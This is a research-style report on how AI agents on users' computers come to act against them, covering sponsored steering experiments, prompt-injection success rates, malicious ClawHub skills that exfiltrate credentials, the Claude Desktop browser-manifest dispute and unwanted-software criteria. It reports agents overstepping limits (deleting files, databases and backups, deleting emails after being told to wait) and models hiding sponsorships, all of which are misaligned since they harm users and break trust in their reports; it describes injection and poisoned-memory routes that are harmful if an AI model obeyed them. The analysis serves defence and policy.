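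A security company is in a weaker legal position if it also sells an agent, as some owners of operating systems do, because the maker of the labelled program could allege that the company wanted to divert customers to its own product. The table shows how the choice of label would then affect the case.

| Label | Security company with no competing agent | Security company with a competing agent |
|---|---|---|
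| "Malicious" or "threat" | Immunity would probably end the case early | Immunity could fail, and the maker could try to prove the label false |
| "Potentially unwanted" | Immunity would probably end the case early | Immunity could fail, but the label is too vague for a false advertising claim; the maker could still challenge the blocking |

If the maker designed the agent to take the documents secretly, a competing company would have a good defence for calling it malicious. If a fault in the model caused the upload, the label could be false under the Ninth Circuit's 2023 definition, because nobody created the agent for a nefarious purpose. The label could also be false after a prompt injection, because the attacker who had the nefarious purpose did not create the agent. The label would be easier to defend for a skill that someone wrote to steal files than for the agent that loaded it.

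The label "potentially unwanted" carries less legal risk, but a security company can still be sued for blocking the program. Enigma's revived claim of business interference under New York law covered automatic quarantine as well as the labels. To win such a claim, a plaintiff must prove that the defendant acted solely out of malice or used dishonest, unfair or improper means. Published criteria and a working way to restore the agent would help a security company defend itself.

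A company that displays "threat detected" above "potentially unwanted application" has still used a word the court considers factual. Adding a button that offers the company's own agent would make the warning look more like advertising than Malwarebytes' upgrade button did. A specific warning, such as "this agent uploaded 40 files to an unfamiliar address", is easier to defend if the company has accurate records, though even a true statement can violate the Lanham Act if it misleads people.

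It is less clear who counts as a competitor. A company that sells tools for monitoring agents does not offer a substitute for the agents, but it may profit when people distrust them. Neither *Zango* nor *Enigma* involved that relationship. The developer of a free agent such as OpenClaw might also struggle to prove lost sales, even when suing a direct rival.

The Ninth Circuit's rulings do not bind other federal appeals courts, which could interpret the immunity differently. Section 230 would give a security company no immunity in a European court applying European law.

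## How do AI agents on a user's computer come to act against the user?

An agent can act against its user because someone profits from it, because its model makes a mistake, or because an attacker takes control. The evidence on these causes is uneven. Researchers have tested sponsored recommendations in controlled experiments, and developers publish the success rates of test attacks on their models, but the evidence that agents have destroyed people's files comes mostly from posts by the people who lost them.

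### Which assistants carry advertising or earn commission

ChatGPT carries advertising in 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had used it by October 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put annualised advertising revenue at $1 billion less than 200 days after launch. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer et al., 2026) cites an audit which found that ChatGPT shows advertisements below the model's answer and separate from it. Such an advertisement may annoy a user, but it need not change what the model recommends.

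Amazon sells sponsored placements inside its shopping assistant, Alexa for Shopping, which it called Rufus until May 2026. So far, these placements seem to have had little effect on the assistant's recommendations. EcomCrew's *Amazon’s AI Recommends Products Your Search Rank Can’t Reach* describes a study in which sponsored listings made up 14.3% of the assistant's picks, and most of those already ranked in ordinary search results. Marketplace Pulse's *Amazon's AI Doesn't Read the Rankings* also concluded that advertising did not yet appear to shape the picks. PPC Land reports that Amazon Basics, Amazon's own brand, accounted for only 0.6% of a sample of recommendations, though that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the brand's products were the best match.

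On an earnings call on 21 October 2026, Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta would charge businesses a fee when Muse helped them complete a sale (Osmonbekov, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, 2026). The fee is compatible with Meta's promise to keep Muse conversations away from its advertising systems, but it gives Meta a reason to send shoppers to businesses that pay.

### What models do when they have a sponsor

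*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as booking assistants for a company that earned commission from certain airlines. The system prompt, the company's standing instructions to the model, which users do not normally see, encouraged but did not require the model to favour those airlines. When a user asked for a flight, the model could recommend a sponsored one or a similar unsponsored one at roughly half the price. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The models recommended it in 64% of trials with users who seemed well off and in 49% with users who seemed poorer.

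In a second experiment, the user asked to book with a particular unsponsored airline. Every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative anyway. The researchers detected no false statements about the flights, but models that raised the alternative failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average.

| Model | Recommended the dearer sponsored flight | Raised a sponsored alternative without disclosing the sponsorship |
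|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% |
| Qwen3 Next | 70% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 98% |

The last column gives the share of cases in which the model had raised an alternative, averaged across the experiment's conditions. Of these five models, Claude Opus 4.5 favoured the sponsor least often but was the least likely to disclose it.

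Wu and colleagues' experiment shows what a company could get AI travel agents to do with a short instruction, not what any travel site does. A reader commenting on Leff's *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights* objected that agents told to prioritise sponsored flights had simply done so. This is only partly right, because the instruction left the choice to the model, and the models chose very differently. When Wu and colleagues also tried telling them to act only in the customer's interest, many favoured the sponsor less, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time.

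*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments with two older OpenAI models and ten open-weight models, which anyone can download. The open-weight models recommended a sponsored flight costing $1,200–1,500 over one costing $500–700 in 46.9% of trials. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rate fell to 1.0%. For the OpenAI models, it fell from 53% to zero. This defence is free, but users have to suspect a problem before they think to use it, and it helps little when an agent buys something without discussing the options.

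Maier and colleagues also tested how models treat a user in financial distress when the system prompt tells them to promote payday lenders. The two OpenAI models promoted the lenders in all 200 trials. The researchers used keywords to detect promotion, so a warning against a lender would have counted, but they found few such cases when they checked a sample of replies.

Steering can also change what people choose. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick a book from a real catalogue. The researchers had designated a random fifth of the titles as "sponsored" without telling most participants. When a search engine placed those titles near the top, 22.4% of participants chose one, close to chance. When a chatbot listed them first but described them neutrally, 26.8% did. When the researchers told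 the chatbot to persuade people, 61.2% did.

A "Sponsored" label and an advance warning reduced the share of people persuaded to 55.5%, which was not a statistically significant drop. A chatbot instructed to hide its intent persuaded fewer people (40.7%), but they were worse at identifying the promoted books (9.5% accuracy). The participants lost little, since the books were free and the sponsored ones were no worse on average. Even so, the experiment suggests that a label would do little to protect people from a persuasive agent.

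### Agents that prefer their maker's products

Free Systems' *The Quiet Bundling* tested two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, by asking each to write programs that use an AI model, without specifying whose. Claude Code chose Anthropic's service more than 80% of the time, and Codex chose OpenAI's almost every time. Users may then have to pay for the service the agent chose.

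When the researchers described the competing service as faster and better documented, Codex mostly switched to it. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, still chose Anthropic's service 88% of the time. Without Claude Code, the same model chose Anthropic's service only 16% of the time, so the difference came from the controlling program. Free Systems attributes the difference largely to a built-in skill for working with Anthropic's service, which the model treated as a reason to choose that service. The skill's description only specified when to use the skill, so the experiment does not show that Anthropic intended this effect.

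A model may also have preferences of its own. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models tended to associate "good" more strongly with their own makers than with rival companies. But these associations do not necessarily determine what a model does. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 preferred OpenAI's service on most runs when it was used outside Claude Code and given no description of either service.

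### Steering by shops and tools

An agent whose maker has no stake in a purchase can still serve the seller's interests. For *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) built nine imitation online marketplaces and asked agents to buy the product that best met a user's request. In a neutral version of each marketplace, agents from five model families bought the best product 78.6% of the time. In a version with the same products and prices but eight common sales techniques, including paid placement, urgency messages and costs that appear late, they did so only 17.3% of the time.

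Paid placement was the most harmful technique. On its own, it reduced the success rate of GPT-5.6 Sol from 100% to 63.3% at a low reasoning setting. With all eight techniques in use, more reasoning raised the model's success rate from 51.7% at the low setting to 90% at the high one. In a larger shop with 2,112 products, however, the model at the high setting succeeded in 90% of neutral runs but in none of the 50 runs with sales techniques, because it never looked beyond the first of 88 pages of results.

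Failed runs often still ended with a product that met the user's basic requirements but was a worse deal. Agent makers can prevent some of these failures. Li and colleagues raised the model's success rate in the larger shop from zero to 80% by making the agent determine the user's objective before browsing and verify its choice before paying.

Advertising can also reach an agent through its tools. In November 2026, Pouryousef and colleagues surveyed servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Such a server can include paid links in the text it returns to the agent, and the user learns that a link is an advertisement only if the model passes that information on. They found evidence of advertising on 579 of 101,363 open servers (0.57%) and in 52 of 122,656 packages that run on a user's own computer (0.04%).

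The practice is therefore rare, although these figures are minimums because the survey could not examine servers that require a login. Only 9.3% of the advertisements had an explicit sponsored label, and 64.9% of the links hid their destination.

### Losing sight of the goal

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to depart over time from the goal in its instructions. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) measured this by giving agents a goal and then exposing them to competing goals, over more than 100,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model processes). All the agents tended to drift further when they had to adapt over a long period and when the experiment pressured them to change course.

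Newer models resist this pressure better. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents had to maximise profits for a fictional hedge fund in a stock-trading simulation, and recent models largely kept to that goal under pressure. But when given the history of a weaker agent that had already drifted from its goal, they often continued in the same direction. Something similar could happen on a home computer if an agent took over a task that a weaker model had begun badly. Both experiments used simulated tasks, so they do not show how often this happens to consumers.

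Li and colleagues found that an agent can also distort a user's goal in a short task by treating word order as a preference the user never expressed. They asked for products with two qualities, such as a light laptop with long battery life, and gave neither quality priority. Of the products it inspected, the agent bought the one that was best on the first quality in 45 of 50 runs. When the researchers reversed the order, it bought the one that was best on the other quality in 41 of 50 runs.

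### Agents that delete files

Several people have reported that an agent deleted files from their computers. Nick Davidov asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork to organise his wife's computer, and it deleted family photos and illustrations from the previous 15 years. Bennett (2026) reports in *AI apologizes for deleting family photos* that Apple's iCloud saved him from losing them.

TechRadar's *Google’s Antigravity AI deleted a developer’s drive and then apologized* describes a developer who asked Google's coding agent to clear a project's cache of temporary files. The agent, running in "Turbo mode", erased the developer's entire D: drive. In July 2026, a Mac user reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had accidentally deleted almost all of his files. Days later, the software engineer Bruno Lemos reported that the same model had deleted his entire production database (Slashdot, 2026). OpenAI had already warned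 about potential risks, according to an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026).

The Antigravity case looks like a misunderstanding, because the developer wanted the agent to delete something and it deleted the wrong thing. An incident at a company called PocketOS is a clearer example of recklessness. Euronews (2026) reported that an agent doing routine work there tried to solve a problem by deleting a database and then all its backups, which took nine seconds. The agent did not ask for confirmation, although it had a rule against destructive commands without the user's explicit approval.

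None of these cases provides good evidence that the agent was pursuing a goal of its own. The agents in the Antigravity and PocketOS cases apologised, and the PocketOS agent also wrote a "confession" listing the rules it had broken. Such statements are weak evidence of why an agent acted, because a model produces them afterwards in reply to an upset user.

Nobody has published a reliable rate for such accidents. The Slashdot discussion quotes an assurance that they happen "extremely rarely", but the assurance doesn't include the number of incidents or users. Some accounts are hard to check. For example, *Claude Opus 5 backup glitched and straight-up deleted users’ folders!* (Rocky, 2026) repeats a Reddit user's claim that Claude Opus 5 erased a personal folder during a backup. Dramatic losses attract attention, but people who lose a few files may never notice. Many of the known victims are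 developers, who probably give agents more access than most people do.

### How often prompt injection works

Prompt injection is possible because a model receives its maker's instructions, the user's request and the material it reads as one stretch of text. Developers train the model to follow the user and to treat a web page or email as information rather than instructions, but this training does not always work.

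Developers publish test results for such attacks in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. The results vary widely with what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its windows and buttons, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without additional safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

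Later models have resisted prompt injection better. In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. It also reported that Claude Sonnet 5 resisted injection better than Sonnet 4.6. According to Anthropic figures quoted by Digital Applied (2026), attacks that adapt to the model's responses succeeded against coding agents 0.41% of the time with Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% with Opus 4.8. These rates are not directly comparable with Opus 4.6's zero, because Anthropic may have used harder attacks in the later tests.

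An attack that rarely succeeds can still be dangerous, because an attacker can put the same text on thousands of pages and needs it to work only once on a given victim. But testers staged these attacks, so the success rates do not measure how many users have been harmed.

### Malicious skills in OpenClaw's registry

Attackers can also give an agent harmful instructions by publishing a skill. OpenClaw users share skills through a public registry called ClawHub. Koi Security began auditing the registry in late January 2026 and on 1 February disclosed a coordinated campaign, later known as ClawHavoc. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) cites Koi's initial count of 341 malicious skills.

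The number soon rose. By 5 February, Antiy CERT, a Chinese security team, had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to 12 publisher accounts, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026). One account had published 677 of them.

The attackers gave their skills names similar to those of popular ones, then inflated download counts and ratings so that the fakes appeared above the originals. Publishing a skill required only a text file and an account more than a week old, and nobody verified the publisher's identity. Once a user installed a malicious skill, it directed the agent to find credentials in predictable places on the computer and send them to the attackers. On Mac and Windows computers, the attackers also installed programs that stole saved passwords, cryptocurrency wallet data and the keys people use to access AI services and remote servers.

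Koi and Antiy counted malicious skills, not victims, and download figures are not a reliable way to estimate the number of victims because the attackers inflated them. The number of malicious skills that remain is also hard to estimate. *After the Party* (2026) found that the number of visible skills nearly doubled in 91 days during the first half of 2026. Three security scanners disagreed about 23,702 (38%) of the 61,990 visible skills that all three covered. A disagreement does not show that a skill is malicious, only that at least one scanner's verdict was unreliable or that the scanners applied different standards.

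### How an agent can change while its program stays the same

An agent that behaved well when the user installed it can later act against the user because of commercial steering, model faults or attacks, even if the installed program has not changed. One reason is that the model often runs on the maker's servers, where the maker can replace it at any time.

When Maier and colleagues repeated the flight experiment, GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight in 45% of trials, down from a rate of about 71% that they calculated from Wu and colleagues' earlier results. The two figures come from different calculations, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Maier and colleagues thought the simplest explanation was that OpenAI had changed the model offered under that name. If so, the change benefited users, but another update could harm them.

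An agent's tools can change in the same way. In 25 of the 52 advertising packages that Pouryousef and colleagues found, the paid links came from a remote server, not from the code on the user's computer. Whoever ran that server could add, replace or remove advertisements without releasing a new version of the package.

A new skill can also change an agent's behaviour. It adds its own files but leaves the agent's main program unchanged. The user may not have chosen the skill. *VeriGrey* (2026) reports that the second most downloaded skill on ClawHub was "Find Skills", which lets an OpenClaw agent find and add other skills by itself.

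An agent's memory can have a similar effect. Suppose an agent reads an email in March with a hidden instruction to copy all future invoices to an attacker's address, and saves this as a user preference. In April, the user asks it to send an invoice to a customer, and it sends the attacker a copy too. By then the email may have been deleted, and the program is still the one the user installed. The experiments on inherited goal drift make such lasting influence plausible, but they did not test saved preferences on people's own computers, and how often it happens there is unknown.

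## Has an AI assistant already been called spyware, and was the charge right?

In April 2026 Alexander Hanff, a privacy and security researcher, accused Anthropic of secretly installing spyware with Claude Desktop, its AI app for Macs. He objected that the app had prepared a connection to his web browsers without asking him. He did not allege that it had stolen data or damaged files.

### What Claude Desktop put in the browsers' folders

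Chrome, Edge, Brave and several other browsers are based on Chromium, an open-source project. They run extensions in a sandbox, which keeps them away from the rest of the computer. Native messaging is an official exception that lets an extension exchange messages with a program outside the browser. To set this up, the program's maker places a small text file, called a native messaging manifest, in a folder that the browser checks. The manifest gives the program's location and lists the extensions that may start it. Password managers often use this method to connect a browser extension to a desktop app.

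Hanff found such a manifest in Brave's folder while debugging one of his own programs, as he describes in *Anthropic silently installed a spyware bridge on my machine*, a post on his blog That Privacy Guy. He had installed Claude Desktop but none of Anthropic's browser extensions. The manifest named a helper program inside the Claude app and three extensions that could start it.

Hanff then audited a second Mac and found seven identical manifests, for Chrome, Brave, Edge, Chromium, Arc, Vivaldi and Opera. He wrote that four of these browsers were not on the machine, but his list of installed apps includes only Chrome and Brave, which implies that five were missing. Claude Desktop's logs recorded 31 completed installations of the manifests. Hanff concluded that the app rewrote the files every time it started, so they would return if a user deleted them.

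The facts are not in serious dispute. Malwarebytes' *Researcher claims Claude Desktop installs “spyware” on macOS* (2026) noted that users on Mastodon, Reddit and LinkedIn were confirming them, mostly on Macs. It was unclear whether the app did the same on Windows or Linux.

The helper program starts only when one of the three listed extensions calls it. Once an extension is connected, Claude can open tabs, read pages, fill in forms and use websites where the user is already logged in. Hanff took this list of abilities from the documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's separate tool for programmers. But Anthropic's *Release notes* announced on 18 December 2025 that Claude Desktop could also control the browser, and the oldest manifest on Hanff's second Mac dates from two days later. The timing suggests Anthropic was preparing for a feature it had publicly announced.

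### Is a dormant capability spyware?

Hanff called the connection "pre-installed spyware capability, silently placed, dormant, waiting for activation". He argued that someone who later installed the extension would be agreeing only to the extension, not to a connection that Anthropic had set up months earlier in several browsers. Anthropic also controls the listed extensions, so it could give them new powers without asking the user to approve the connection again. An attacker who took over one of them would already have a way out of the browser's sandbox.

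By this argument, much ordinary software would count as spyware. A browser could upload every password it stores, and almost any program that updates itself could start collecting data after its next update. Hanff showed only that notice and consent were missing. To count as spyware, the connection would also have to collect or send information. He presented the attacks as threat scenarios and did not claim that anyone was carrying them out.

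Hanff also overstated how much the manifests would help an attacker. He wrote that without them an attacker would have to create one, which would either prompt the user or require higher privileges. But Claude Desktop had created seven without prompting him, so a malicious program already running on the Mac could presumably do the same. The manifests are more useful to an attacker who controls one of the listed extensions but cannot yet run a program outside the browser. His claim that prompt injection could compromise the feature "roughly one time in four" used Anthropic's result without defences, and the rate with defences was 11.2%.

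Pieter Arntz, who wrote the Malwarebytes article, thought it unfair to say that Claude Desktop installed spyware. But he agreed that it gave attackers more to target, and that wanting browser features did not excuse Anthropic for installing the files silently, especially for browsers that were not installed. Noah M. Kenney, a security researcher at Digital 520, confirmed Hanff's discovery but also disagreed with the word "spyware", according to eWeek's *Claude Desktop’s Silent Browser Link Sparks Privacy Concerns* (2026).

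Darrow, a legal technology company, went further in Anthropic's defence. It compared the manifests to plumbing installed before anyone needs it, and said that password managers and meeting assistants commonly do the same. It argued that a viable privacy claim requires evidence that the software actually collected data. But it advised companies to tell users about such components and explain how to disable them.

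The comparison with password managers leaves out AI agents' vulnerability to prompt injection, an important difference described in Antiy CERT's *Risk Analysis of Unauthorized Pre-Configuration of High-Privilege Browser Communication Channels* (June 2026). A password manager does not take instructions from web pages, so connecting an agent to both the browser and programs outside it carries an additional risk.

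Antiy was harsher than Malwarebytes. It called the connection a structural design flaw and a possible route for remote intrusion, although it accepted that Anthropic had probably wanted to spare users extra prompts. But Antiy described a theoretical attack and reported no victims. In one place, the AI-translated English edition of its analysis states that the connection can operate without an installed extension, which contradicts Antiy's own account of how native messaging works. Antiy also ended by promoting the development of secure Chinese desktop agents, so it had an interest in the comparison.

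Some descriptions of the case went beyond the evidence. The OECD's *Anthropic's Claude Desktop Secretly Installs Browser Backdoor on macOS* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, stated that use of the app led to "unauthorized access and control over user browsers". Hanff had found preparations for access but no instance of anyone using it. The entry carries a notice that it does not represent the OECD's official views.

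### Anthropic's response and the complaint in Malta

Malwarebytes asked Anthropic for a response and found no public rebuttal. On 27 April, nine days after Hanff's first post, eWeek reported that Anthropic had still not commented publicly.

On 21 April, Hanff had sent Anthropic a cease-and-desist notice, which he published on That Privacy Guy. It gave the company 72 hours to release an update that removed the manifests and reinstalled them only after the user installed the matching extension. He threatened civil and criminal complaints, but added that he used Anthropic's services every day and was not against the company.

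On 27 April he complained to Malta's data protection regulator that Anthropic had breached Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, the EU rule on storing information on a user's device, by writing to his device 18 times since 9 March. This complaint does not need the evidence of collection that Darrow demanded, because Article 5(3) covers the storage itself. Without consent, Anthropic would have to argue that the files were strictly necessary, which would be hard to show when the user had never asked Claude to use a browser.

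The Maltese regulator did not decide whether Hanff was right. In a later post on That Privacy Guy, he reported that the regulator had transferred his complaint to Ireland on 5 May because Anthropic's European users deal with its Irish company. The regulator also said that Maltese law did not let it investigate the ePrivacy claim against a company established elsewhere, and told him to take that claim to the Irish regulator. Hanff doubted that Ireland would investigate a breach on a device in Malta and said he would complain to the European Commission about Malta's law. No regulator or court has publicly ruled on the manifests.

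It is also unclear whether Anthropic has changed the app. Antiy wrote that Anthropic later added an authorisation switch, but did not identify the version or give a source. Neither the manifests nor such a switch appears in Anthropic's release notes from April to 12 November 2026, but these are mainly about new features and models, so a small change could easily be missing.

Anthropic's current *Get started with Claude in Chrome* tells users of Claude Desktop to turn on a connector in the app's settings and install the extension. It does not specify when the app creates its manifests. The extension requests a native messaging permission during installation, so the user has a choice in the browser before the connection can work. But the help page still lists Chrome as the only supported browser, which makes it harder to justify placing files for Arc or Opera.

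Anthropic is more cautious with Claude Code, which installs its own manifest when the user first enables the Chrome integration, according to the company's documentation. This is close to what Hanff wanted for Claude Desktop, and it shows that Anthropic could offer browser control without setting up the connection in advance.

Claude Desktop users also have an alternative to the extension. Anthropic's *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork* describes a browser inside the desktop app that shares nothing from the user's own browser unless the user chooses to share it. This doesn't show that Anthropic has stopped creating the manifests, but the company now has less reason to create them for people who may never use the extension.

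### The label that Microsoft's rules support

Microsoft's rules on notice, consent and removal are useful for judging the case, although the company wrote its criteria mainly for Windows and has not announced a verdict on Claude Desktop.

Claude Desktop does worst at notifying users, because Hanff saw no message about the manifests during installation or normal use. He could find them only by searching hidden folders or reading the app's log.

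Whether Hanff consented is less clear. He had agreed to install Claude Desktop, and the helper program was part of it. The manifests placed outside the app were only text files, so Anthropic had not secretly installed a second program. It had also used the browsers' official method of connecting to other software. But few people would expect an AI app to change the settings of every Chromium browser on its list, including browsers they have not installed. Agreeing to install the app is therefore weak evidence of informed consent to the manifests.

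Microsoft's rules on removal mainly concern whether a user can uninstall a program, and Hanff could remove Claude Desktop. Any manifests left behind would then point to a helper that no longer existed. But a user who wanted to keep the app could not permanently remove the connection by deleting the manifests. This conflicts with the broader principle of user control, although the manifests do not clearly match Microsoft's examples.

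| Possible label | Does the evidence support it? |
|---|---|
| Backdoor, a type of malware | No. Nobody showed that the manifests gave an attacker remote access |
| Spyware | No. Nobody showed that the connection collected or sent data |
| Potentially unwanted application | Weakly. The behaviour does not match advertising, bundling or Microsoft's other main types |
| Unwanted software | Partly. Notice was missing, and deleting the files did not last |

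"Unwanted software" is the closest fit, but it describes the silent installation better than the whole app. Defender can remove software with that label, and many Claude Desktop users would not want to lose the app over a few inactive text files. A warning that identified the manifests and offered to remove them would fit the evidence better than flagging the entire program.

AppEsteem's rules on undisclosed components and reserved permissions address dormant capabilities more directly than Microsoft's rules do. An analyst applying AppEsteem's rules could object to the manifests without calling them spyware or proving that anyone had misused them.

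### Microsoft Recall and the apps that block it

Microsoft faced a similar accusation over Recall, a Windows feature announced in May 2024 for a new range of PCs. Recall takes a screenshot every few seconds and uses AI to make the screenshots searchable, so a user can find a web page or document they remember seeing. Microsoft said the screenshots would stay on the user's computer, but critics compared the feature to spyware because it would build a detailed record of almost everything a person did.

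The security researcher Kevin Beaumont found that an early version of Microsoft's Recall stored the text from its screenshots in an unencrypted database. Malware that got onto the computer could copy months of messages and browsing history at once, without having to monitor the user for months. Microsoft had also planned to turn Recall on by default.

In June 2024 Microsoft postponed the launch and made Recall optional. It later encrypted the stored data, required users to confirm their identity through Windows Hello before opening it, and let them uninstall the feature. It also added a filter for passwords, card numbers and other sensitive details, but Tom's Hardware reported in December 2024 that a preview version had still captured card details typed into a Notepad window. Microsoft released Recall more widely in April 2025.

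Recall collects far more information than anyone has shown Claude Desktop's manifests to collect. But the released version has a stronger claim to consent, because users have to turn it on and its main purpose is to record their screens. Anthropic did not ask users before preparing Claude's connection, though the connection had not collected anything. Neither the released Recall nor the Claude connection fits the usual definition of spyware. The original plan for Recall came closer, since it would have recorded people who had never chosen to turn it on.

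Consent is harder to establish when a screen shows other people's information. If one person in a private chat turns on Recall, it can save everyone else's messages, including those set to disappear. Signal, an encrypted messaging app, responded in May 2025 by blocking screenshots of its Windows app by default. It used a setting designed to stop people copying protected films, which makes the app's window appear blank in screenshots. Signal acknowledged that this could interfere with screen readers and other accessibility tools, and let users turn the protection off. It said it chose this method because Microsoft had not given developers a proper way to exclude their apps from Recall.

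Two months later, the browser maker Brave introduced a narrower method. Recall does not record private browsing windows, so Brave began marking all its windows as private for Recall's purposes. This kept a person's browsing out of Recall while still allowing ordinary screenshots. Signal and Brave could protect only their own windows, but AdGuard, which makes ad-blocking software, added an option to disable Recall across the whole computer, including for apps whose makers had done nothing about it.

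## Which existing criteria fit an AI agent, and which do not?

Most rules on unwanted software concern what a program's maker discloses and how the program installs, runs and uninstalls. These rules apply to AI agents with little change. They are harder to apply to the actions an agent takes during a task, because the user asks for a result and leaves the agent to choose the steps.

Suppose a free shopping agent runs on a Windows laptop. Its user types "buy me a good kettle for under $50". The agent searches several shops in the browser, compares the products, fills in the delivery address and pays with a saved card. It keeps product pages and receipts in a folder on the laptop and clears out old ones from time to time. The agent's maker earns commission from some of the shops. There are four versions:

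- The honest version tells users about the commission in the installer and beside each recommendation, and ignores it when ranking products.
- The sponsored version ranks products from paying shops higher and tells users nothing about the payments.
- The deleting version ranks products honestly, but a fault in its model sometimes leads it to delete users' own files while it clears out old receipts.
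- The hijacked version is a copy of the honest version to which the user has added a skill that promises to find discount codes. The skill also makes the agent send the user's saved passwords to a stranger.

### Rules that carry over

The rules on undisclosed installation need almost no change. If an agent's installer adds a second program without disclosing it, the maker breaks the same rules as an adware company. The rules can also cover add-ons that an agent fetches on its own. AppEsteem's ACR-042 allows an app to install unrelated components only after the user permits it through an explicit action. An agent that adds a skill mid-task has no such permission, though the maker of a shopping agent could argue that a skill for comparing kettles is a related component.

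Existing criteria also cover hidden activity. Under ACR-084, an app fails if it keeps running after the user closes its window and doesn't notify them, unless it needs to run all the time, as antivirus software does. A shopping agent that watches for price cuts could qualify for this exception, but its maker would still have to disclose the background process and let users control it.

Uninstalling an app must remove its programs and scheduled tasks and end whatever earns money for its maker. If a shopping agent left its commission codes in the browser, the maker would keep earning from purchases the agent had nothing to do with.

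ACR-006, on disclosing how an app makes money, names affiliate links, so it covers the shopping agent's commission. A similar rule from US regulators requires endorsers to disclose connections that might affect how much weight their recommendations deserve. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a Stanford University policy brief, argues that this rule should in theory apply to agents, but that it is unclear whether regulators will enforce it when an agent acts without the consumer's direct involvement.

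Microsoft requires software to notify users and get their consent before it transmits data about their activities. An agent whose model runs on a remote server transmits data constantly, so its maker has to explain this at the start. If the maker also passed shopping histories to a market research company, the agent would fit Microsoft's description of marketing software, a type of potentially unwanted application (PUA), even if users had agreed, because the description makes no exception for consent.

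### Rules that ordinary agent work would break

Other rules describe things that a useful agent does routinely. Microsoft lists opening browser windows without authorisation as a sign of unwanted software. A user who asks an agent to find a kettle has authorised the windows needed to find one, but AppEsteem's version of the rule, ACR-088, requires each window to result from a direct user action. An agent that opens windows to check prices while the user is asleep would break it. ACR-088 applies only to certification, so breaking it would not by itself put the agent on the Deceptor list.

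ACR-089 could classify a consumer AI agent as unwanted software, because it prohibits clicking on advertisements and links "automatically or unexpectedly", and an agent shops by clicking on links automatically. AppEsteem's guidance also prohibits automated actions when the recipient does not expect automation. The user expects the agent to fill a shopping basket, but the shop may not. If the agent clicks on a sponsored search result, the advertiser pays for a visit made by software.

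A note for testers on ACR-085, which concerns sensitive information, requires that when an app uses a search engine such as Google, the user's search data go only to that search engine. Read literally, this would stop a local agent that searches Google from also sending the query to its own remote model.

One of these rules, ACR-050, is worth keeping in full. Under it, makers may guide users through the permission prompts of a browser or operating system, but they "cannot answer on their behalf". An agent that operates a computer through its windows and buttons can click "Allow" itself, so the prompt gives the user no protection from the agent.

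Most of the other conflicts disappear if an analyst treats the user's request as authorisation. Several rules already make an exception for an app's main purpose. ACR-104, for example, lets an app redirect searches if the maker offered the app for that purpose and clearly notifies the user. Such an exception works for a shopping agent because shopping is a limited purpose. The maker of a general-purpose agent, which can supposedly do anything on a computer, could claim the exception for almost any act.

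The rules also rely on a program behaving the same way each time it runs. Under ACR-097, an app that behaves differently on a virtual machine may be designed to evade testers. But an agent's behavior varies between runs even on the same machine, so a single comparison is poor evidence of evasion.

### What does "do my shopping" authorise?

A maker accused of harming users can reply that the users gave the agent broad permission. This defence was easier to judge with older software, because an analyst could compare a list of disclosed behaviours with what the program did. *AI Agents are not ready* explains that the user of an agent specifies the goal and the system selects the actions. An instruction such as "Do my shopping" therefore gives the analyst no list of actions to compare with what the agent did.

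The judge in the Honey case held that letting software into part of a computer does not authorise it to do damage there. The defence misses this distinction because it treats permission to use something as permission for whatever follows. In the kettle example, the user has plainly authorised the agent to read product pages, enter an address and spend up to $50 on the saved card, but has not authorised it to buy a second kettle with that card.

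Some cases are easy to judge because the user set a limit. Genasci Smith and colleagues cite a security researcher at Meta who told her OpenClaw agent to recommend emails for deletion and wait for her approval. She reported that it deleted emails anyway. Her general permission to use the inbox did not cover these deletions, because she had specifically told the agent to wait.

When the user has given no specific instruction, the best available test is whether a reasonable user would have expected the act. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than they expected. Reasonable people could disagree about whether that booking passes the test, but they would agree that an agent that sent the user's passwords to a stranger fails it. The test therefore works better for serious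 departures from what the user expected than for disappointing choices.

### The four versions under three sets of rules

The honest version probably would not meet Microsoft's criteria for malicious or unwanted software, although Windows might warn users about it at first because few people had downloaded it. The nearest PUA type is advertising software, which covers promotions that a program displays in other software. The agent fits this type if it inserts advertisements into a shop's page, but not if it keeps its recommendations in its own window.

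The honest version could still break AppEsteem's ACR-110, which protects other businesses, by replacing a reviewer's commission code with its own, even if it told the user. Critics accuse Honey of replacing reviewers' codes in this way.

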